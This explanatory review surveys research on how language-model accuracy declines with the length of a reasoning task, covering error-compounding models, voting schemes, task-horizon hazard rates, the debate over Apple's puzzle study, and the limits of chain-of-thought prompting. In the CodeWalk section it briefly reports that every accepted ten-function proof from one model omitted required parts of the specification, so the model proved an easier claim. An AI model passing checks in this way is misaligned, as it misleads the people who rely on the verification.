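Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest a shared cause at the level of tokens. A long list of digits contains many similar tokens, and a model's attention is never perfectly precise. The small deviations can push in the same direction and add up until a wrong token becomes more likely than the right one. The errors at different positions are then correlated, and Raju and Netrapalli report that the independent-error formula fits their data poorly. They propose

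accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q* / (2*rn*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

where *n* is the length of the task, *r* is a rate of noise per token, and *q* is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. With *q* = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(*rn*²)). Accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks, then drops, but on very long tasks it falls more slowly than *p*ⁿ.

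They tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and adding numbers, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted well in most cases, with some systematic deviations and one outright failure. With two adjustable numbers instead of one, it should fit somewhat better than *p*ⁿ anyway. A good fit also does not establish that imprecise attention causes the errors.

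### The argument that long answers are doomed

In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun applied the simple model to tokens instead of steps to argue that language models of the current type are "doomed". If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is almost never right.

Dziri and co-authors reported in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. With four-digit numbers, its accuracy was 4%, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Dziri and co-authors concluded that models solve such problems by matching pieces of solutions they have seen, without necessarily learning a general method. They also argued mathematically that accuracy can fall rapidly as problems grow, and their appendix derives this separately for operations done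 in parallel and in sequence.

Accumulated errors alone do not explain the multiplication results. Multiplying three-digit numbers by hand takes 9 one-digit multiplications, and four-digit numbers take 16. Even if the larger problem had twice as many steps in total, the simple model would predict an accuracy of 0.59², or 35%, instead of the observed 4%. A fall to 4% would require about six times as many steps. GPT-4 must have become less accurate at individual steps or had no reliable method for the longer problem. Either explanation fits the idea of matching familiar pieces better than it fits a constant error rate.

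These results are out of date as a measure of what models can do. Raju and Netrapalli cite their own tests as evidence against a basic inability to chain operations. The models they tested could apply a long series of multiplications and additions, though accuracy declined in a regular way.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that most tokens carry little risk. They cite research in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If *k* of the *n* tokens are critical, with error rate *e*ₖ, and the others have a much lower rate *e*₀, then

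P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*ₖ)ᵏ × (1 − *e*₀)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With 90 critical tokens at a 1% error rate and no errors elsewhere, a 1,000-token answer is right 40% of the time. Under LeCun's assumptions, the figure is 0.004%.

This reply works well for an essay or a wordy solution, but less well for long chains of steps. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text and may even stop growing. In a coin story, though, each new person adds a position that the model must get right, so the number of critical tokens grows in proportion to the number of people. Arbuzov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on one set of problems.

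LeCun's conclusion depends more on the assumption that the error rate stays fixed. The probability *p*ⁿ goes to zero for any *p* below 1, but the fall could begin at 10 steps or at 10 million. Lowering the error rate delays the fall, and so does catching mistakes before the next step uses them.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) caught mistakes by taking a vote on every step. They used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position.

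The system asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The chance of a perfect solution is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. For replies of normal length, Meyerson and colleagues found an error rate of around one in a thousand. At that rate, a system that accepts the first reply for each move has practically no chance of completing a million moves without a mistake. If the system instead keeps sampling until one answer leads by two votes, the chance rises to 35%, and with a lead of three votes it is 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs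 few extra votes per move.

With a lead of three, the system completed all the moves without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without built-in reasoning. In earlier trials, the error rate per move had stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew, as assumed in the simple model. This was probably because each call started afresh with a short prompt, without a growing history that could cause mistakes.

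Voting fails if the model keeps repeating the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded badly formatted replies and those longer than 750 tokens. The model tended to write at length when its reasoning was muddled, and about 10% of replies over that limit were wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

On Checkers Jumping, the mistakes were too consistent for voting to fix. If a model is right only 40% of the time on a move and its wrong answers are all the same, the correct answer wins 23% of the time when winning requires a lead of three votes, and under 2% when it requires a lead of ten. Pushkin and Abbé found that voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76% on the version with 143 moves, but left it at zero on the version with 195.

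They got past the hard moves by giving the model slightly more context. When its votes on a move disagreed, they had it write eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then counted the votes for the current move across these longer answers. This way, o4-mini completed the 195-move version 76% of the time. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to reconsider. GPT-5.2 was also more likely to get a hard move right just after making a correct one, so whether a written history helps or harms can depend on whether it is correct.

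Both experiments supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and a short program can solve either puzzle. The experiments show that a model can carry out a very long procedure, but many real problems aren't already divided into steps small enough to vote on.

### A half-life for long tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the simple model to tasks not divided into equal steps. The data came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and covered 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. The length of a task is the time a person needs for it. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, which survival analysis calls a constant hazard rate. Each agent then has a half-life, so if it completes half of all one-day tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

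The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, compared with the predicted factor of about three.

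In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the hypothesis that the failure rate is constant. A more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, has an extra number that lets the failure rate change over time. This number is 1 if the rate is constant and lower if the rate declines. It was below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Agents did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate would predict.

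Zhao showed that this pattern can arise even if the failure rate stays constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have one of four hours. An agent with a constant failure rate on each kind would complete 73% of 15-minute tasks, 45% of 60-minute tasks and 42% of 75-minute tasks. In relative terms, its success rate falls by 27% over the first 15 minutes but by only about 7% between 60 and 75 minutes, because by then nearly all its successes come from the easier kind. Ord's 2025 paper had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

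METR ran the same tasks several times, which gives some information about how much tasks differ. In these runs, Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and for some of the strongest models the estimates suggested that it rises. This interpretation assumes that the early part of a long task is no harder than a short task, which was false in Zhao's experiment with the coefficients. We therefore can't tell from METR's data whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task.

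### What survives of the simple model

The shape of the curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. The table compares three formulas, each adjusted to give 50% success at 100 steps. The middle column uses Raju and Netrapalli's formula with *q* = 2, and the last uses a Weibull curve with the shape parameter of 0.6 that Ord reports for agents.

| Steps | Constant per-step accuracy | Correlated token errors | Weibull curve |
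|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84 | 100 | 74 |
| 50 | 71 | 94 | 63 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 25 | 16 | 35 |
| 400 | 6 | 4 | 20 |

The success rate would stay above 99% for only one step with constant accuracy, but for 38 steps with correlated token errors. On the Weibull curve, it would be below 99% after one step. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to how long a problem can be before errors become a practical concern.

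Multiplying probabilities remains valid if each step has its own. The chance of getting every step right is always

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the chance of getting that step right after getting all the earlier ones right. This follows from the rules of probability and holds even when errors share a cause. The mistake is to replace all these numbers with the accuracy measured on a single step, which would have greatly overestimated Qwen3-32B on the running sum.

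Halving the chance of failure at every step still lets a model complete more steps, but the number doubles only if later steps are no harder than earlier ones. The simple formula is most accurate when each step is small, similar to the others and done with a short, fresh prompt, as in the Tower of Hanoi experiment. For a single long chain of thought, it is at best a rough guide, and it doesn't predict the abrupt falls in accuracy seen in some puzzle tests.

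## Gradual decline or sudden collapse

Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, but their accuracy still falls as problems get longer. Researchers disagree about whether it falls gradually or collapses once problems reach a certain length. The difference matters because it gives a clue to why accuracy falls.

Suppose a model solves half of all 100-step problems. If every step carries the same risk of error, accuracy falls exponentially, and the model solves 93% of 10-step problems but only 0.1% of 1,000-step problems. Accuracy could instead fall linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each tenfold increase in steps lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points, the model solves 75% of 10-step problems and 25% of 1,000-step problems. If accuracy collapses at a sharp threshold near 100 steps, the model solves all the 10-step problems and none of the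 1,000-step problems.

An exponential fall in accuracy suggests that the model makes independent errors at each step. A sharp drop at a certain problem size suggests that something runs out or stops working there, such as the space for the answer or the model's method. A straight-line fall against the logarithm of the number of steps could come from averaging many kinds of problem, each with its own sharp threshold. If those thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 steps to 1 million, the average accuracy falls in a straight line over that range.

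The shape of the curve also depends on which measure of difficulty is on the horizontal axis. The Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right, with independent errors, would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. This is an ordinary exponential decline in the number of moves, but it looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks.

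### Four puzzles from Apple

The best-known claim of collapse comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. They varied the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, checkers in Checkers Jumping, blocks in the stacking puzzle Blocks World, and pairs of actors and agents in River Crossing. In River Crossing, the pairs must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

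The models had to list every move, and a simulator rejected any list with an illegal move or the wrong final position. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model got 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues found that on small puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, reasoning gave a clear advantage. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. With 25 attempts, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%, but the fall was much too large to be due to chance.

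Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse, even though they were well below their token limits. This was clearest in o3-mini. The researchers took this as a sign of a limit in how these models scale up their reasoning.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also tested the Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks as without the algorithm, which suggests that finding the method was not the main difficulty.

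The number of moves did not explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained fewer examples of River Crossing.

### Impossible crossings and answers that do not fit

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Its three objections varied in strength. Lawsen later described the piece as a joke that had spread further than intended and acknowledged that it contained mistakes.

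The strongest objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. For the larger puzzles, the researchers used a boat with three seats, which can take at most five pairs across safely, but they still counted models as failing with six or more. This makes the results for six or more pairs meaningless, but it does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

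Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the 64,000-token output limit, but this is true only of the larger puzzles. If each move takes about 10 tokens, a list of moves for 8 disks takes about 2,600 tokens, one for 10 disks about 10,000, and one for 13 disks about 82,000. Only the 13-disk list exceeds the limit, yet accuracy had already collapsed by about 8 to 10 disks. Lawsen calculated that much smaller puzzles would reach the limit because the estimate assumed that token use grows with the square of the number of moves.

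The limit could still matter at 10 disks if the model tracks the position of every disk while it thinks. At 60 tokens per move, that would take about 61,000 tokens before the model started its answer. At 8 disks, the same working would take about 15,000 tokens, so running out of tokens can't explain failures there.

Some models also wrote that they were cutting the list short to save space. This would explain the shrinking effort without any failure of reasoning, since a model that has to print a thousand moves may describe the pattern and stop. A model that does this still fails the task, but for a different reason than losing track of the disks.

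Finally, Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and several of them wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they knew the method, but it is weak evidence that they could carry it out, because the computer executes all 32,767 moves and the program is a standard textbook exercise. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025), Song, Yue and Zhang gave models a Python interpreter and an external scratchpad, and found that reasoning models then did better than non-reasoning ones at every level of difficulty. That may be enough for someone who only needs the answer, but it doesn't establish how many steps a model can carry out in writing.

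Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and found that models could solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable puzzles. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because a crossing with that many pairs needs a boat with at least four seats, which allows a simple routine: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across.

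"Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking" partly supports Apple's findings on the Tower of Hanoi. Models in its experiments produced the solution a few moves at a time, which removes most of the pressure on output length, but they still ran into trouble at around eight disks.

As described earlier, GPT-4.1 mini solved the 20-disk puzzle without error, so eight or ten disks is not an absolute limit. But it did so in a system that asked for one move at a time, whereas Shojaee and colleagues tested what a model can do in one long reply.

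### Later models on the same puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer or comparable models on nine puzzles. Three of the puzzles came from the Apple study, and the others included Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and Boolean satisfiability, which requires setting each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. Each puzzle had five or more levels. The prompts gave the rules but no solved examples, and a program checked every answer.

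All six models solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4. In Checkers Jumping, several models failed from level 2, and all of them failed by the top levels, though GPT-5 Pro lasted longest. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro also did best on River Crossing. Overall, GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of its tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, so newer models could clearly solve harder problems than older ones before failing, but they still failed when the problems got hard enough.

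Utsho and colleagues conclude that accuracy collapses abruptly, but their design could hardly have distinguished a collapse from a gradual decline. They appear to report a single outcome for each model, puzzle and level. With one attempt per level, a model's score can only be 0% or 100%, so even a gradual decline would appear as a sudden drop. They also define the collapse point as the level where accuracy falls most steeply, and such a point exists even when the decline is gradual.

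The study counts a result as a "collapse", rather than a wrong answer, when the model gave no complete, readable answer within its budget. Nearly half of Kimi K2's results were collapses, while GPT-5 Pro had almost none. The researchers did not raise the budget for harder levels, so some collapses may be due to the limited budget more than to poor reasoning.

An abrupt fall in accuracy is weak evidence that a model is matching patterns rather than reasoning. Utsho and colleagues expected genuine algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly, but a person following the right algorithm also stops abruptly when they run out of paper to write on. In the Tower of Hanoi calculation above, accuracy falls steeply even though the error rate per step and the method stay the same. Utsho and colleagues themselves use the same pⁿ approximation to explain why accuracy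 on the puzzle should drop sharply.

### A straight line over a million steps

The best evidence for a gradual decline comes from *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which tested a far wider range of lengths. Models had to work out the answers to programming problems from the website LeetCode themselves instead of writing code. The paper counted steps by running a correct program on each input and counting the lines it executed, so a three-line loop that runs ten times counts as 30 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

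| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed lines | 100 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Median | 1,197 | 30,683 | 183,628 |
| Number of test cases | 696 | 908 | 769 |
| GPT-5 | 84.2 | 48.3 | 27.8 |
| o3 | 65.4 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.1 | 29.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.3 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

Ding and colleagues found that accuracy fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of lines. R², the share of the variation in accuracy that this linear fit accounts for, was 0.964 for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a rough check, the medians in the table show GPT-5 losing about 25 points per tenfold increase in lines between the first two levels and about 26 between the last two. Claude Opus 4.5 fits less neatly, with losses of about 26 and 15 points.

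GPT-5's results rule out a constant error rate per executed line. It solved 84.2% of problems with about 1,200 executed lines, so at a constant rate it would have solved about 1% of those with 30,700, but it solved 48.3%. The straight-line trend can't hold everywhere either, because extending it would put GPT-5's accuracy above 100% for problems with fewer than about 300 executed lines and below zero for those with more than about 2 million.

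The models were probably not carrying out all these steps. Ding and colleagues estimate that each line takes at least 10 tokens of reasoning, so a Level 3 problem would need about a million tokens. Qwen3-32B solved 13.5% of Level 3 problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, so it must have guessed those answers or found shorter routes to them. The horizontal axis therefore measures the work of one particular program, and the curve partly reflects how often a shortcut exists.

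The researchers tried to remove problems with easy shortcuts by dropping any that GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved five times out of five at Level 3. This makes the test harder, but it also steepens the decline for those two models because it removes the problems they did best on at Level 3. The median input also grew from 66 tokens at Level 1 to 2,702 at Level 3, so the number of steps was not the only thing that changed.

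Giving models more room to write made little difference. Extending Qwen3-8B's context window from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 changed its scores by at most 0.3 points. A higher effort setting raised GPT-5's score by 2.4 points at Level 1 and 5.8 at Level 3. QwQ's failed attempts were longer than its successful ones, often because it kept returning to answers it had already rejected. In the Apple puzzles, models instead wrote less as they began to fail, so writing less is not a general sign that a model has reached its limit.

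The benchmark mixes more than 300 kinds of problem at each level, so averaging over different thresholds could produce much of the straight line. But QwQ also declined gradually on single problems, so averaging is not the whole explanation. When QwQ had to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, its accuracy fell linearly with the logarithm of the list's length and reached zero at 1,000 numbers. About 98% of the equations it wrote were correct, and its usual mistake was to overlook a number in the list or give the wrong position for it. In a word-search puzzle, accuracy fell linearly with the length of the word rather than with its logarithm.

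### Two claims of a threshold

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, compare the failure of logical reasoning to water freezing. They scored each logic problem's difficulty by counting its logical operators and inference steps, giving more weight to harder operators such as "either … or, but not both". They took the square root of the total and sorted the problems into nine bins by score. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

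| Difficulty bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.0 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 82.6 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 59.1 | 53.5 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 | 85.1 | 74.9 | 60.0 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 38.9 | 36.6 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100.0 | 94.6 | 82.3 | 84.1 | 79.0 | 70.1 | 45.5 | 32.0 | 34.3 |

These results look more like a gradual decline than a sudden collapse. GPT-4.1 Mini loses 51.5 points over eight intervals, with a largest single drop of 12.5. Qwen2.5-7B falls fairly steadily until it nears chance level, then levels off because its accuracy can hardly fall further. Qwen3-14B gives the best support for a threshold, with a drop of 25 points between bins 6 and 7, but it had already lost 30 points by then.

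The square root also affects the curve's shape, because the same horizontal distance covers a larger increase in difficulty towards the right. Moving from a score of 3 to 4 adds 7 to the underlying total, while moving from 8 to 9 adds 17. Zhang and colleagues chose the square root because it correlated best with accuracy, though only slightly better than no transformation (−0.399 against −0.391).

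They also report that a chain of thought raised accuracy but did not change the point where accuracy begins to fall. For Qwen2.5-7B, it added 15 points on the easiest third of the difficulty range, 9 on the middle third and only 1 on the hardest, where the model was near chance level with or without it. The result may not carry over to models trained to write long reasoning, because the longest responses among those whose length the researchers analysed were only about 400 tokens.

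Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found what looks like a cleaner threshold in algebra. In *Beyond Accuracy*, they told seven models to solve expressions step by step, with each operation applied to the result of the one before. GPT-4o Mini scored 100% on chains of one to four operations and 0% on chains of five to twelve. Most of the other models also began to fail at five or six operations, but less abruptly. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3 still got some nine-operation chains right.

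The sample size makes it hard to know how sharp the drop was. Patil and colleagues state that each level had 50 problems, but they report scores of 17%, 25% and 67%, which are impossible with 50 problems but would fit groups of four or six. If a level had only four problems, a model with a true accuracy of 85% at four steps and 30% at five would score 100% and then 0% about one time in eight. With seven models and several such tests, a drop like this somewhere in the results would not be surprising. The numbers in the problems could also grow as the chain got longer, up to 500,000, so later steps could involve harder arithmetic.

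The same study found another apparent threshold, this time in all seven models. They scored 100% on sums of up to 12 small products, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5, and 0% on sums of 30 or more. Patil and colleagues attribute this to a fixed limit on working memory in the transformer design, because a model with 235 billion parameters failed at the same point as one with 8 billion.

That conclusion goes too far, because transformers can get well past 30 terms. A model that writes down each product only needs to keep a running total, and GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers in the tests on long sums described earlier. A shared limit on reply length would also make large and small models fail together, and the study does not state what limit it used.

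### Two shapes from one model

The same model's accuracy can decline gradually on one task and collapse on another. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) showed this by joining existing programming problems into longer ones. The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT-5.6 Sol solved.

| Task | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how running time grows | 68.8 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
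| Judging whether two programs do the same thing | 98.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Repairing bugs | 100.0 | 86.5 | 78.6 | – |
| Completing proofs about programs | 94.0 | 69.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

In the running-time task, several functions run in sequence, and the model chooses one of seven labels for how quickly the total time grows with the input. The steps depend on each other, because a function that outputs a longer list makes the next one slower. But a mistake about one function often leaves the final label unchanged if another function dominates the total. The model scored 68.8% on single functions and 35.0% on sequences of ten. If it had needed to judge all ten functions correctly and independently, it would have scored about 2%.

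Accuracy falls much faster when the task is a proof. The model has to add statements to a program so that Verus, a proof checker for the language Rust, accepts the whole program. Every function needs a correct proof, and what the model proves about one function must be strong enough to justify the call to the next. If the model had an independent 94% chance of success on each function, it would succeed on 83% of programs with three functions and 54% of programs with ten. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35% and zero. The extra failures must come from the connections between functions, or from proofs that get harder inside a longer program.

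The bug-repair task shows the effect of such connections more directly. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed every bug that Fang and colleagues tested alone, but it sometimes failed to fix all of them when they appeared together in the same code.

Even the gradual curves are uncertain. There are only 80 running-time problems at each length, so the score of 35.0% has a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 46%. Nothing was measured between three parts and ten, so the curves would not show a sharp fall at seven, for example. The ten-part problems are also unusual, because the researchers kept only chains whose correct label differed from that of the slowest function, and just 3.6% of the ten-part chains they checked met this condition.

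An average can also hide a steep decline. In the task of comparing two programs, half of the pairs were equivalent. On pairs that differed, GPT-5.6 Sol was right at least 98.8% of the time at every length. On equivalent pairs, its accuracy fell from 97.7% to 45.8% as the programs grew, and it increasingly answered that they differed. One difference is enough to show that two programs are not equivalent, but confirming that they are requires checking every part. The combined score fell to 72.3%, a drop half as large as the one on equivalent pairs.

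The sharpest drop in the study was in a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, whose accuracy on the running-time task fell from 53.8% with one function to 3.8% with two and stayed near zero after that. Almost all of these failures were timeouts. The model had 4,096 tokens and 300 seconds, which was enough for one function but not for two, and Fang and colleagues counted unfinished replies as wrong. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the model would have reached the right answer with more tokens and time.

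GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero on ten-function proofs may also be partly due to the system's limit of ten repair rounds. At two and three functions, every proof that the checker rejected had used all ten rounds, so some might have passed with more. At ten functions, the checker accepted 19 of the model's 100 attempts, but all 19 left out required parts of the program's specification, so the model had proved something easier than the task.

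## Where the instruction adds little or does harm

Most of the tests so far used arithmetic, logic or puzzles, where a solver has intermediate results to write down. On many other tasks, a chain of thought improves accuracy by almost nothing, and on a few it lowers accuracy. Asking for one also makes less difference to models that reason without being asked.

### The kind of task

*To CoT or not to CoT?* provides the broadest evidence. Sprague, Yin and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answering, giving 1,218 comparisons. On average, a chain of thought added 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as the coin problem or sorting words), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% with direct answering and 56.8% with a chain of thought.

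Sprague and colleagues don't count that last difference as a benefit, because a chain of thought uses more computation. They argue that a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

Sprague and colleagues' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern as published comparisons, which may favour tasks on which the method works. A zero-shot instruction raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but by little or nothing on most questions about common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension.

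On datasets outside mathematics and symbolic problems, step-by-step instructions still produced a significant gain in 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset, under a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Of these gains, 26 came from MMLU and its harder version, MMLU Pro, which include mathematics questions. Ten models also improved on StrategyQA, whose questions are meant to be broken into parts.

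On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain from step-by-step instructions came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. This finding is a little circular, because an equals sign in the reply means the model had already found something to calculate. It supports the idea that written steps help with calculation, but users can't fully rely on it to predict which questions will benefit.

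### Making a plan and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of a problem the written steps help with. They divided the work into planning, which turns the question into precise equations or rules, and execution, which works out the answer from them. In one problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. A plan for finding Kelly's number is a short program that divides 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

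After seeing a few solved examples, the models wrote such plans for mathematics and logic problems. They then either answered immediately or worked through the plan in writing. In a third version, a Python interpreter or a logic solver executed the plan instead.

Answering immediately after making a plan usually produced only a small part of the gain over direct answering. Most of the gain came when the model worked through the steps in writing, with or without a formal plan. The external solver usually did better still, because it doesn't make calculation errors. Lean programs beat written reasoning on six-digit numbers for the same reason.

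A solver can only help with problems that have a clear formal version. One question in CommonsenseQA, a common-sense benchmark, is where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and there is nothing to calculate, so a model that misses it has no intermediate result to write down that would lead it there.

Written reasoning does not always help with problems that need several steps. Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. Ariel and colleagues measured a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from ten supplied passages.

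One likely reason is that the steps are too few and too easy. The large models that Detkov and colleagues tested could answer every two-hop question in one forward pass when the prompt contained the facts, so writing down the first hop would not have helped. If a model fails such a question because it misreads a passage, a chain of thought may repeat the misreading.

Written steps also do little when the hard part is finding a rule. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) reports tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a smaller model on abstract pattern puzzles. A chain of thought did not improve results overall, and it lowered the accuracy of all three models on one multiple-choice set. These are old models, but the result fits the distinction between planning and execution, since a model can't apply a rule it hasn't found.

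### Models that write out their reasoning anyway

In 2022, the instruction worked because models would otherwise have answered immediately, which many no longer do. When Ariel and colleagues gave 29 open models GSM8K problems without saying whether to show working, the answers were almost always longer than 16 tokens.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured what the instruction still adds in such cases. It tested three models from 2024 on the GSM8K problems, first with no instruction and then with "Let's think step by step" placed at the start of each reply. Mathstral was trained specifically for mathematics. The last column gives each model's best score with 1 to 16 worked examples from the dataset.

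| Model | Question only | With the instruction | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The instruction cut Llama's failures by 43%, but Mathstral's by only 14% and Qwen's by only 20%. Mathstral and Qwen each gained 2.3 points, or about 30 of the 1,319 problems.

Llama may have gained more because it sometimes gave its answer before its reasoning. In one problem, someone mixes two fruit drinks, spills a liter and wants to know how much water is left. Llama began with "16 liters", reached the correct total of 15 while explaining, then gave more reasoning that ended at 16 again. Reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it, and beginning the reply with the instruction makes it less likely that the answer will come first. Pushkin and colleagues picked the problem to contrast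 Llama with Mathstral, which solved it step by step without being told to.

They expect that models will eventually do best with no instruction, but in their own tests all three models still did better with it. The worked examples did more harm, lowering Mathstral's score by almost ten points, perhaps because it had to imitate an unfamiliar style.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School compared ordinary models with reasoning models in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). They asked each question 25 times, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a prompt from random variation. According to Ariel and colleagues, the study found that the instruction helped ordinary models, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to reasoning models.

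Ariel and colleagues object that part of this pattern could come from reasoning in the supposedly direct answers. But Meincke and colleagues also compared the instruction with just asking the question, which is what most users do. If a model already reasons in that case, the instruction adds little, however the model would have scored when forced to answer directly.

#### A study that found large gains

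Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning models. They tested smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The table gives the results for three of them on MATH and on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition.

| Model | Test | Question only | With the instruction | With five worked examples |
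|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | AIME | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| R1-8B | AIME | 36.7 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| R1-32B | AIME | 10.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| R1-7B | MATH | 29.4 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| R1-8B | MATH | 64.3 | 68.4 | 66.7 |
| R1-32B | MATH | 42.3 | 75.6 | 79.0 |

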